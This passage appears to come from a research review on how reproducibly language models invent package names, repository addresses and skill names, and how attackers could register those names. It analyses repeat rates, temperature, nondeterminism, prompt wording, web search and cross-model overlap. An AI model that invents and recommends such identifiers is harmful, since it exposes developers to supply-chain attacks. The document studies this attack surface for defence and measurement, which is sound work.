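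Spira and colleagues report that a single address made up more than half of the answers in 26 of the 60 pairs, and at least 90% in 12. These counts include correct addresses, such as the one GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always gave for ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop. A pair-by-pair check of the paper's tables shows that the most frequent address was correct in 4 of the 26 pairs and 3 of the 12. A single wrong address therefore made up more than half of the answers in 22 pairs, and at least 90% in 9.

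Some of these answers are not fabrications. When asked for a project called oh-my-opencode, Opus 4.5 gave the address of Oh My Zsh, an unrelated project, in 98 of 100 answers. A user who followed that answer would get the wrong code, but nobody could register the address because it already exists. Other addresses don't exist, but outsiders can't register them. Opus 4.5 placed the project vibe-kanban under Anthropic's GitHub account in all 100 answers, and only Anthropic can create a repository there.

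With 100 runs per pair, an observed share of 50% means a true rate between about 40% and 60%. But these shares describe ten repositories, each too new for most of the models to have learned about it. The results for the older controls suggest that a typical request to clone a well-known project would produce few fabrications.

### Why the figures don't line up

An example shows how much depends on the choice of name. Suppose a model always invents a package in response to a certain prompt. It gives one name half the time and each of 50 other names 1% of the time.

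A researcher who runs the prompt once and then follows whatever name appeared, as Spracklen and colleagues did, has an even chance of following the common name and an even chance of following a rare one. The expected repeat rate is 25.5%. In general, when the possible names have probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1, it is

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

because a name's chance of entering the test is the same as its chance of returning later. A researcher who runs the prompt ten times and counts the dominant name, as Yuan and colleagues did, will get about 5 out of 10. Someone who lists all 51 names and averages their repeat rates will get 2%. On Spira and colleagues' criterion, whether one address takes more than half of 100 answers, the result would be close to a coin toss. The model is the same in every case.

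The 25.5% is the chance that an invented name seen in one run will appear again in the next. The 50% is how often users will see the model's most frequent invented name, which anyone can find by running the prompt many times. The 2% describes a typical name on a long list of inventions, so it would be a poor guide to the risk from the most frequent one.

The studies also started from different prompts, as the table shows.

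| Study | Prompts and runs | Name counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 500 that had produced an invented package, 10 runs each | The name seen earlier | All ten runs for 43%, none for 39% |
| Lanyado | 20 that had produced an invented package, 100 runs each | Apparently the name seen earlier | 13.6% to 24.2%, by model |
| Yuan and colleagues | 500 random requests for skills, 10 runs each | The most frequent invented name | 7.8 of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.5 to 2.0 for open-weight models |
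| Spira and colleagues | 10 recent repositories, 100 runs each | The most frequent address, right or wrong | Over half of answers in 26 of 60 pairs |

The 43% and 78% figures therefore don't show that models have become more repetitive since 2024. Even the closest comparison, between the 43% of package names and the 53% of Sonnet's skill names that appeared in all ten runs, is inexact because the package names were fixed before the runs and the skill names were picked afterwards. Sonnet's result does show that strong repetition still occurs in a 2026 model, although Yuan and colleagues don't state the temperature they used for this test.

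### The missing test of current models

There appears to be no published rerun of the ten-repeat package test on models from 2026, so 43% is still the most recent repeat rate for packages. Churilov ran the same prompts only once each, which updates the fabrication rate but not the repeat rate.

The closest evidence comes from a small experiment by Raj and Sahu (2026) in *Names Can Hurt*. They gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and checked the package names in its answers with a detector for invented ones, which flagged 114 answers. When they repeated those 114 requests at a higher temperature, the detector flagged 86 of the new answers (75%). This counts any flagged package, even if its name differed from the one flagged the first time, and about half of the flagged names were real packages. The result suggests that a prompt that produces an invented name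 once will often do so again, but it doesn't show that the same name returns.

Cost is probably not why no one has done a proper rerun. Churilov estimates that a project of about 200,000 answers costs around $1,160. At that rate, running 500 prompts ten times on each of five models would cost about $145.

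## Changing the settings, the wording, the tools and the user

Repeat tests keep the prompt and configuration fixed, but developers vary both. One may use a coding assistant that can search the web while another uses a model without tools at a low temperature, and they will probably word the request differently. An invented name that appeared in all ten of a researcher's runs might therefore appear for most developers or for hardly any.

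### How temperature changes the odds

Suppose the candidates for the next token have probabilities $p_i$ at a temperature of 1. At temperature $T$, the probabilities become

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table shows three candidates that start at 60%, 30% and 10%, along with the chance that two runs pick the same one.

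| Temperature | First candidate | Second | Third | Two runs agree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 37% |

As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token gets almost all the probability. At exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

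A low temperature therefore makes a model consistent but not necessarily correct. If the invention is the candidate at 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts its probability to 20%, and greedy decoding removes it. If the invention is the candidate at 60%, the same changes raise its probability to 78% and then to 100%.

The effect compounds over a name because the formula applies to every token. If each token in a four-token name has a 95% chance at temperature 1, the name appears in 81% of runs. If each token also has only one alternative, the name appears in 99% of runs at temperature 0.5 and 44% at temperature 2.

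Greedy decoding can also hide the most common invention. Suppose an invented name starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Two equally likely names start with A, and only one starts with B. At temperature 1, the B name is the most common, at 40% against 30% for each A name. At temperature 0 it never appears, because greedy decoding always picks A as the first token. An auditor who tests only at temperature 0 would miss the name that users at ordinary settings see most.

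### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, yet the same prompt can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while cancelling the two large numbers first leaves 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other users' traffic changes the batch size, so it can slightly alter the probabilities the model computes. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks.

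Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of the changed software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 before the change.

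Counting 80 different answers overstates the disagreement, at least where the answers first diverged, because Queens is in New York City. A test of fabrications should compare the names or facts in the answers rather than the full text.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two candidate tokens must be for batching to change which one leads. They compared a small Qwen model's leading token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At each of those positions, the first candidate had been at most about 5% more likely than the second, as with 41% against 40%. In a coarser number format that is common in practice, the leading token changed at about 1% of positions.

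An invented name that is clearly more probable than the alternatives should therefore survive these rounding effects if the text before it stays the same. That text is more likely to change when a model writes a page of reasoning or code before naming a package. At 0.19% per token, and assuming tokens change independently, a ten-token answer would change about 2% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 85% of the time.

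Experiments on long answers fit this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems diverged somewhere under greedy decoding in a 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit one. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched models between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, which changed the output for between 49% and 100% of prompts. These experiments didn't track invented names, so they don't show how often a name would change along with the text around it.

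Identical answers in one session don't prove that a service is deterministic either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model using greedy decoding gave the same answer to a prompt run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different answer in a batch of 8.

### What different settings do to invented names

Spracklen and colleagues varied the temperature for the same four models from their repeat test. For the two GPT models, the share of invented packages rose slightly between 0 and 1 and then sharply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum of 2. The two open models accept temperatures up to 5, and at the highest values they named more invented packages than real ones. These rates don't measure how often the same invented names recur. The extra inventions at high temperatures are probably less repeatable, because a higher temperature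 spreads probability over more names.

The researchers also tried discarding unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p drops any token far less likely than the top one. With these filters, the fabrication rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. It should have fallen if fabrications came from chance draws of unlikely tokens. This suggests that invented names often consist of likely tokens, which would also explain why they repeat.

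However, the test may have been too weak to show much. If the open models listed packages at a temperature of 0.01, as in the main experiment, they would have picked a candidate with a 51% probability over one with 49% in about 98% of draws, so a filter would have had almost nothing to remove.

For skills, temperature mostly changed which false name a model gave. Yuan and colleagues ran 4,000 of their prompts on models with web search at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found little improvement in the fabrication rate. When the prompt called for a skill for troubleshooting the service Retell AI, the model GLM-4.5 gave four different false names across the temperatures and never the real one. All four were plausible paraphrases of what the skill does. A user would be making the same mistake with any of them, but an attacker who registered one would not receive requests for the other three.

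Unit 42 tested its prompts about web addresses at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Dead addresses, % of distinct addresses |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 34.64 |
| 0.7 | 32.52 |
| 1.5 | 43.10 |

The lowest temperature was not the safest, though the first two settings differ little. Part of the rise at 1.5 may come from counting each distinct address once, since a higher temperature produces more variants of the same wrong address. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so ordinary questions may give lower rates at every setting.

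Unit 42 also uses a measure called "thermal hallucination persistence" for how consistently a model produces the same invented domain. It gives special weight to domains that appear even at a temperature of 0.1. One domain that a phisher later registered had appeared in both models' output and at all three temperatures. Unit 42 hasn't published a formula or a distribution of scores for the measure, so readers can't compare it with a repeat rate.

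A test at low temperature can find the name a model is most likely to invent for a prompt, but testers have to use users' actual settings to learn how many users will see it. In the example with candidates at 60%, 30% and 10%, the second candidate would appear only about once in 1,000 runs at a temperature of 0.1. Seeing a name even once at that setting is therefore good evidence that it is the most likely invention. But the most likely invention can still be uncommon at ordinary settings. If one name has a 12% chance at temperature 1 and eleven others have 8% each, the first name appears in about 84% of runs at 0.1.

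Some settings are hidden from the user, such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Two services can offer the same model at different precisions. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, asked five sizes of Qwen model for commands that install Go packages. Reducing the smallest model to 4 bits raised its share of invented packages from 53.6% to 98.8% on one set of prompts. Most results went in that direction, but on another set the same reduction lowered a larger model's rate from 34.0% to 10.2%. Reducing models to 8 bits usually added a few percentage points. Haque and colleagues report the rates but not which names recurred, so a list of packages invented by the full model may not match those invented by its compressed version.

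### Wording and web search

When a model has a tool that can look things up, the wording of a prompt can matter because it affects whether the model uses the tool. Spira and colleagues tested this in Cursor CLI, a command-line coding assistant. They asked three models to clone librepods, a recent project that supports Apple's AirPods on other devices, using nine phrasings and running each one 20 times per model. They then tried four of the phrasings on four other recent projects, for 1,500 runs in total.

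The runs produced 1,381 usable addresses. When the model searched the web first, 877 of 939 addresses (93.4%) were correct. Without a search, 438 of 442 (99.1%) were hallucinated, a category that includes some real but unrelated repositories as well as invented ones.

The models chose when to search, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A large effect is still plausible for recent projects, since models without tools nearly always got those wrong. They rarely got well-known older projects wrong, so searching could make only a small difference for those.

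The table gives five of the nine phrasings for librepods. The first number in each cell is the percentage of runs with a search, and the second is the percentage of usable addresses that were wrong.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "clone librepods" | 94 / 6 | 0 / 100 | 94 / 6 |
| "I need to clone librepods" | 79 / 26 | 45 / 65 | 100 / 0 |
| "what's the git clone command for librepods" | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 5 |
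| "write a shell command to clone librepods" | 40 / 60 | 85 / 15 | 47 / 53 |
| "print a shell command to clone librepods" | 10 / 90 | 80 / 20 | 0 / 100 |

A study that tests only one phrasing could rank the models backwards. Sonnet was wrong every time when the prompt was "clone librepods", while the other two models were almost never wrong, but it was by far the most accurate when the prompt was "print a shell command to clone librepods".

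The error rate users experience depends on how often they use each phrasing. Weighting all nine phrasings equally gives an average of about 21% for Gemini and GPT-5.2 and 54% for Sonnet. But people probably type a short command much more often than some of the others, which would raise Sonnet's figure and lower the other two. A realistic estimate needs data on how people phrase their requests, which the experiment wasn't designed to collect.

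Even the question form, which worked well for librepods, failed for a project called antigravity-manager. All three models gave a wrong address in about half of the runs, because other projects have similar names and the search didn't identify which one the user meant. Adding up the reported rates suggests that this project accounts for most of the 62 errors that followed a search.

The false name can also come from the prompt. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 prompts, including requests to use packages that don't exist. When a prompt misspelled the name of a real package, models produced a fabrication 14% of the time. They were about seven times as likely to do so when the name was fictional but plausible. Ten of the twelve prompts about fictional npm packages misled at least 16 of the 17 models. Agreement between models is high partly because the prompt gave them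 all the same false name. Studies of reproducibility should therefore separate these cases from names that models invent themselves.

### When a search confirms the wrong thing

Web search was much less effective for skills. Yuan and colleagues told the models with a search tool to search before recommending anything, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still fabricated 49.4% of its distinct skill names and GLM-4.5-Air fabricated 51.4%.

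They attribute this to the search results. Many invented skill names are generic descriptions of a task, such as editing text, or the names of well-known programs. A web search for one returns plenty of relevant pages, which show that the task or program exists but not that anyone has published a skill under that name. In the repository test, by contrast, a successful search leads to the project's own page, whose address contains the owner's name that the model lacked.

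The skills study shows that a model can have a search tool, and even use it, without checking the identifier, so an evaluator should record what the model searched for and whether the results contained the exact name. The study doesn't show that search had no effect, because it didn't run the same model with and without it. The only configuration without search, Claude Opus 4.7, had a rate of 36.7%, but it is a different model with more recent training data.

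Searching the registry can fail too. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, an AI assistant, to install three skills from the ClawHub skill registry using their English titles, but the skills' documentation was in Chinese. The assistant settled on a wrong, unregistered name in all 30 trials, and ClawHub's own search didn't return the right skills in its top ten results.

### The same model in different applications

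An application can affect a model's error rate because it determines which tools the model has, what instructions it receives and often whether it checks an answer. In Spira and colleagues' tests of ten recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 without tools gave the wrong address 72.3% of the time. Inside Cursor CLI, it searched in 73% of runs and made no errors in 155 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs there, and its error rate fell less, from 96.5% to 71.5%. The requests were also worded differently in the two settings, so the application may not explain the whole change.

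Google's assistant, Gemini CLI, gave wrong addresses more often than Cursor CLI did with a related model. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of runs and gave a usable address in 287 of 500. 235 of those addresses were wrong, which is 82% of them and 47% of all runs. In Cursor CLI, the newer Gemini 3 Flash searched far more often and was one of four models with error rates between 1.5% and 8%. Both the model and the application differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

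A test of two versions of Cursor CLI comes closer to isolating the effect of the application. Both ran Gemini 3 Flash and received requests for librepods in three phrasings, with 20 runs each. The version from January 2026 searched in 5% to 15% of runs, and every usable address it produced was the same invented one. In the April version, "clone librepods" triggered a search in 95% of runs, and the error rate was 5.6%. For "print a shell command to clone librepods", the error rate was still 90%. By April, a repeat rate measured in January would have been badly out of date for one phrasing and roughly right for another, although the named model was the same.

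Running a model inside an application can also make its errors more uniform. When asked to print a command that would clone the project vibe-kanban, Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own gave its most frequent invented address in 35% of answers. In Gemini CLI, it gave the same address in 84% of answers. The second figure excludes malformed answers, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. An attacker or auditor who queries only the bare model could still underestimate how predictable a product's errors are.

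The application greatly changed how many skill names the model invented. Yuan and colleagues sent the same 15,000 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly and through the coding agent Claude Code. The model invented 2,982 distinct names when prompted directly and 81 through Claude Code, mainly because Claude Code named no skill for 90.9% of prompts. But 34.6% of the distinct names Claude Code did give were invented, compared with 49.4% for direct prompting, so users still had good reason to check its recommendations.

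### What may differ between users

Two people who type the same words into the same product may send the model different text, depending on what the application adds. The best evidence on added text comes from an experiment by Spira and colleagues on a popular skill whose name begins with "skill". Assistants often dropped that word and tried to install a nonexistent skill with the shorter name.

The researchers suspected that ClawHub's instruction file led models to shorten the name. Assistants load this file before installing a skill, and it uses the word "skill" throughout. The researchers gave the file to six chat models and asked what command an assistant should run to install this skill. The models gave the shortened name in 48 of 60 trials (80%). When the researchers replaced the word "skill" in the file with other words, the number fell to 17 (28%). Ten of those 17 came from Claude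 Opus 4.6, which gave the shortened name every time with either version. The user's request stayed the same, so the drop came from changing text that users would not normally see.

The request also mattered. With the original file in place, only the two Gemini models gave the shortened name when asked to "print a shell command". Without the file, no model gave that name in response to the same request, but several invented other packages or addresses, so removing the cause of one repeated fabrication doesn't necessarily make the answer correct.

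System prompts complicate a comparison in the skills study too. Yuan and colleagues found that models invented an average of 43.1% of names for questions from developer forums and 29.4% for prompts based on real skills' descriptions. They point out that many forum questions have no matching skill. But the system prompt for forum questions also described an assistant with "deep knowledge" of skills, while the one for the other prompts described a careful assistant that should return an empty list instead of guessing. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the users' questions and how much from the system prompts.

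There is little evidence on whether fabrications recur across languages. The ClawHub result shows that English requests can fail for skills documented in Chinese, but the researchers didn't try the same requests in Chinese. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a benchmark for Indian languages, compares instructions in English with instructions in the language of the question, but it measures accuracy and hallucination rates, not whether models invent the same identifier in different languages.

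The main studies of invented identifiers compare models, prompts and applications, and they give little direct evidence about memory, location or account type. In their skill tests, Spira and colleagues started every trial with a fresh assistant that had no long-term memory or personalisation. This makes the trials comparable, but they don't show whether an assistant that has worked with somebody for months would give the same name. The instruction-file experiment shows that added text can have a large effect, but it doesn't show that personal details usually have one.

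To measure this, a researcher could create several realistic user profiles and run the same prompt many times under each. An overall repeat rate of 50% could mean that every user has an even chance of seeing the name on each attempt, or that half of the users always see it and the other half never do. If everyone asked five times, about 97% of users would see the name at least once in the first case, but only 50% in the second. An auditor with a single account would measure about 50% in the first case and either 0% or 100% in the second, so more runs from that account would not show whether the rate differs between users.

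## Comparing tasks, models and versions

Most invented names come from only one model. Spracklen and colleagues found that only one of their 16 models produced each of 81% of the distinct invented package names, and Yuan and colleagues report 92.8% for skill names across 12 configurations. Yet Churilov found 104 package names that all five tested models invented. These results are compatible because the names that models share are few but come up often.

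### How far two models' inventions overlap

The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of names that both models invented by the number that either of them invented:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In Churilov's data, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap the most. They invented 1,005 different names between them and had 344 in common, so their similarity is 344/1,005, or 0.342. The mean over all ten pairs of models is 0.219. The lowest value, 0.173, is for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

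The fraction of names that two lists share is higher than their similarity score. The DeepSeek and GPT lists contain 1,349 entries in total, counting the 344 shared names twice, or about 675 per model on average. About half of an average list therefore also appears on the other one, although the similarity is only about a third. At the mean similarity of 0.219, two lists of equal length would share about 36% of their names.

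Jaccard similarity also depends on how long the lists are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 2,982 skill names when Yuan and colleagues prompted it directly and 81 when it ran inside Claude Code. Even if all 81 were among the 2,982, the similarity would be only 0.027. The share of the 81 that are also among the 2,982 would better show whether prompting the model directly reveals the names it invents inside Claude Code, but the study doesn't report that share.

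Even two runs of the same model would score below 1, because its inventions vary from run to run. Each model in Churilov's study answered each prompt only once, so an invention that didn't come up that time counts as absent. In the ten-repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues, roughly half of the invented names came back in an average run. If that held here, two runs of one model would share about half their names, giving a similarity of about 0.33, or somewhat more because a name can also come back for a different prompt. DeepSeek and GPT have about the same similarity to each other. Nobody has published how similar the 2026 models are to themselves across runs, so it isn't clear whether these two share about half of their repeatable inventions or nearly all of them.

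### Few names, many mentions

Counting mentions instead of distinct names gives a different result. Churilov reports how often the models mentioned the 104 universal names and how many times each model mentioned an invented name. The five models' totals add up to 6,363 mentions of invented names, and the shares below are based on that sum.

| | Distinct names | Share of names | Invented mentions | Share of mentions | Mentions per name |
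|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 4.6% | 2,699 | 42.4% | 26.0 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 95.4% | 3,664 | 57.6% | 1.7 |

Less than 5% of the invented package names are ones that each of the five models invented, but those names account for 42% of all mentions of invented packages.

Some of this gap follows from the definition, because a name must be mentioned at least five times to come from all five models and at least twice to be shared at all. The 42% also comes from sending each of Churilov's prompts once to each model, whereas real users ask some questions far more often than others. The figure includes 148 mentions of the four Ember names that no outsider can register.

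The GitHub addresses that Spira and colleagues collected are similarly concentrated. Their six models gave 1,616 distinct owner-and-project combinations, and only 18 of those were both open to registration and common to two or more models. But two of the 18 came from all six models, and these two appeared in 406 of the 1,602 answers that contained a registrable address.

### The skills study's "events"

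Yuan and colleagues make a similar argument about skills. They report that 410 invented names each came from at least two configurations, and that these make up 7.2% of the distinct invented names but 15.3% of "all 6,212 hallucination events". They take this to mean that models recommend the shared names more often.

The totals suggest that an "event" is one configuration giving a name at least once, however many times it repeats that name. The study found 5,669 distinct invented names, 5,259 of which came from only one configuration each. Subtracting 5,259 from the 6,212 events leaves 953 for the shared names, which is the reported 15.3%. This works only if practically every unshared name counts as one event. Another table in the paper, on skill names that match existing packages, counts this way too, with 170 records for 85 names from two configurations and 90 records for 30 names from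 three.

Under this method, a shared name always counts at least twice. The figure therefore rises from 7.2% to 15.3% only because the average shared name came from 2.3 configurations. The increase doesn't measure how often users would see these names.

The 92.8% figure has a more serious problem. The paper's counts of the names each configuration invented add up to 18,338, about three times the number of events. If 5,259 names came from one configuration each, the 410 shared names would have to account for the other 13,079 entries. Each shared name would then have come from about 32 configurations on average, but the study had only 12. The two sets of figures can't describe the same data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If all 18,338 entries reduce to 5,669 distinct names, the average name came from more than three configurations, and sharing is much more common than the paper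 reports. Yuan and colleagues have released the models' responses, so somebody could recount the names. Until then, the 81% figure for packages is better evidence that most invented names come from only one model.

The study's repetition test gives more direct evidence that different models produce some of the same skill names. Of the names that a configuration gave most often for a prompt, 219 came from at least two models. Six models produced classification-model-builder, the name the researchers later claimed with a placeholder.

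### The same name for different tasks

A model can also invent the same package name in response to different prompts, which matters because two developers seldom have exactly the same task. Churilov's figures imply that this is common. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 935 answers with at least one invented package, but invented only 605 distinct names. Each prompt ran once, so at least 330 of those answers must have repeated a name invented for another prompt.

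One such name, @opentelemetry/auto, is harmless to print because only the owner of the @opentelemetry family could publish it. Haiku loaded this nonexistent package when asked for code to set up a tool that monitors software. While choosing examples for the paper, Churilov found the same name in the answer to a different prompt and skipped it.

It isn't clear how different the tasks can be before a name stops recurring. Half of the prompts came from descriptions of popular packages, and many packages do similar jobs, so some prompts probably ask for almost the same thing. Grouping the prompts by topic and counting how many groups each name appears in would show how widely names recur across different tasks.

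Sometimes a model repeats the same kind of mistake but produces different names. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 different skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials (91%), it settled on a name that nobody had registered. The names varied with the request, but they were formed in the same two ways. OpenClaw either dropped a word from the skill's name or converted its display title into an identifier when the real identifier was different. The researchers chose skills whose names made these mistakes likely, so 91% isn't a typical error rate. But a tester who only looked for identical names across tasks would have missed a very predictable error.

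Repetition within one conversation is weaker evidence of reproducibility than repetition across separate conversations. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the same wrong citations often came back in later turns. The paper attributes this to the model treating its earlier mistakes as context. A model that copies its previous answer might not give that answer in a new conversation, so repeat tests should start each run in a new one.

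### Why different models invent the same name

Models are more likely to invent an identifier if the real one appeared after their training data ended. This is probably the main reason the models tested by Spira and colleagues were wrong far more often on recent projects (92.4%) than on old ones (0.9%). The old projects were also much more famous, with at least 184,000 GitHub stars each (users star a project to bookmark it), while the recent ones had at most 51,000. Age seems to matter among the recent projects too. The models got the owner right for only three of the ten, and two of those were the oldest, created in January and February 2025.

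The same pattern holds for packages, but it is weaker. All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on Python had a higher fabrication rate, by about 10% on average, for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year.

A gap in the training data explains why several models get the same thing wrong, but to produce the same wrong name they must also guess in the same way. For GitHub addresses, models often guess that the owner's account has the same name as the project. For librepods, this was the most common answer from five of the six models, and four of them gave it in at least 76% of runs. The researchers later registered that account for a test. Across the ten recent projects, the pattern appeared in 40 of the 60 model-project pairs. Addresses of this kind made up 46% to 47% of the GPT models' addresses, 15% to 38% of the Gemini models' and 10% to 16% of the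 Claude models'.

Other guesses are more specific to one model. For four of the ten projects, Claude Opus 4.5 most often named Anthropic, its developer, as the owner. Gemini 2.5 Pro most often named Microsoft for two of them. Differences like these help explain why models with the same gap in their knowledge still produce mostly different names.

Many shared package names look like slightly altered real ones. Of Churilov's 104 universal names, 54 are one character away from a registered package, and these account for 58% of the mentions. Registries hold so many packages that some invented names would be this close to a real one by chance. Churilov stopped using a looser test, which allowed a two-character difference, because 81 of the 104 names matched a registered package.

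Some invented names also come from other registries. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages on npm, while eight other registries together accounted for only 0.8%. Of the invented skill names that Yuan and colleagues collected, 851 (15%) match a package on PyPI or npm. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since npm alone has millions of names. But borrowing would help explain why models share invented names, because every model's training data includes the popular packages. In the skills data, 14.8% of the names that match a package came from more than one configuration, compared with 5.9% of the others. This comparison uses the same doubtful totals as the 92.8%, so it is only suggestive.

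Few of the invented names belonged to deleted packages, which may still have existed when the models' training data were collected. Spracklen and colleagues identified 12,871 Python packages that had disappeared from PyPI, but only 133 of them appeared among the invented names, making up about 0.17% of those names.

Shared training text is harder to test, because companies don't publish their training data. Churilov suggests it as one reason for the universal names, along with naming conventions that models apply too widely, but can't separate the two. Shared text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models from one company presumably learn from much of the same text, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a similarity of only 0.176, the second lowest of the ten pairs. Spracklen and colleagues, who tested three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models,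 were also surprised by how rarely models from one family shared an invention.

Models can also share a mistake because they read the same text while answering. For example, one instruction file seems to make assistants drop the word "skill" from a skill's name. When Spira and colleagues tried four models on that skill in OpenClaw, the models chose the same nonexistent name in 38 of 40 trials. Differences in training wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

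The amount of overlap also depends on the type of mistake. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 programming tasks and looked for invented crates (Rust packages). The average similarity between models was about 0.44 when a model seemed to mistake a module inside a real crate for a separate crate, and about 0.16 for all other invented names.

The 0.44 probably contains many false alarms. Zheng and colleagues describe extracting the first part of any path in the code, such as "thread" in "thread::spawn", and comparing it with a list of crates. But "thread::spawn" is correct if the program has already imported the standard thread module, and they don't mention checking for this. Five of the ten most frequent "inventions" are ordinary Rust type names with an extra "t" in front, probably because the extraction misread a tab character, which programs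 often write as "\t". Errors like these inflate the overlap, just as import names did for Python. The 0.16 is more useful, though some of the tab errors may be in that group too.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Research on other kinds of questions also finds that models make similar mistakes, but its figures are hard to compare because the questions differ in how many wrong answers they allow. If two models both get a true-or-false question wrong, they must have given the same answer. With four options, two models that pick wrong options at random will agree a third of the time. Models can invent so many different package names that an exact match almost never happens by chance.

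Some studies record only whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answers. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, reports an overlap of 65.8% between two DeepSeek models and 66.8% between two versions of Grok 4. High failure rates alone force some overlap. On the benchmark's history questions, one model hallucinated on about 90% and another on about 83%, so they must have failed together on at least 73%.

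Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a question wrongly choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for those similarities.

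Agreement above the random level doesn't prove that two models learned a mistake from the same place. If every model tends to pick the same wrong option, two models that err independently will still agree more often than random choices would. Kim and colleagues found some pairs that are harder to explain this way. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers know of no public link between the two.

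In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote a multiple-choice question about something that doesn't exist and marked one option as correct. Other models then tried to answer it. Across 13 models from four families, they picked the marked option 54% of the time. So the models tend to favor similar answers, but they only had to choose from the options they were given. For two models to invent the same package name, each has to generate it without seeing it first.

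Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much it helps to choose models from different families. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is what the correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. The correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. If both models accept 20% of false claims, using models from different families lowers the chance of a shared error only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured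 rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This study and Kim and colleagues both find that models from the same family make somewhat more similar mistakes, but the package studies found little sign of this. The task may explain the difference. A company's models might misjudge the same claims and still make up different names, because small differences in token probabilities matter much more when a model has to write an exact string.

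### From one version to the next

A new version of a model can have a lower fabrication rate without becoming less useful to an attacker. Suppose a model fabricates two names, each in 50% of its answers to a certain prompt. If the next version fabricates each name in 25% of answers, the overall rate halves, and so does each name's value to an attacker. If it instead stops producing one name and still gives the other in 50% of answers, the overall rate also halves, but the remaining name is as useful as before to an attacker who has registered it.

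Most comparisons between versions report only the overall fabrication rate. *HalluHard* found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated substantially less than GPT-5, but it didn't track individual fabrications from one version to the next. A rate can also fall because a model declines to answer more often. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about facts too obscure for them to know. When they didn't answer correctly, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98% to 99% of the time, while the small GPT-5 models did so only 3% to 4% of the time.

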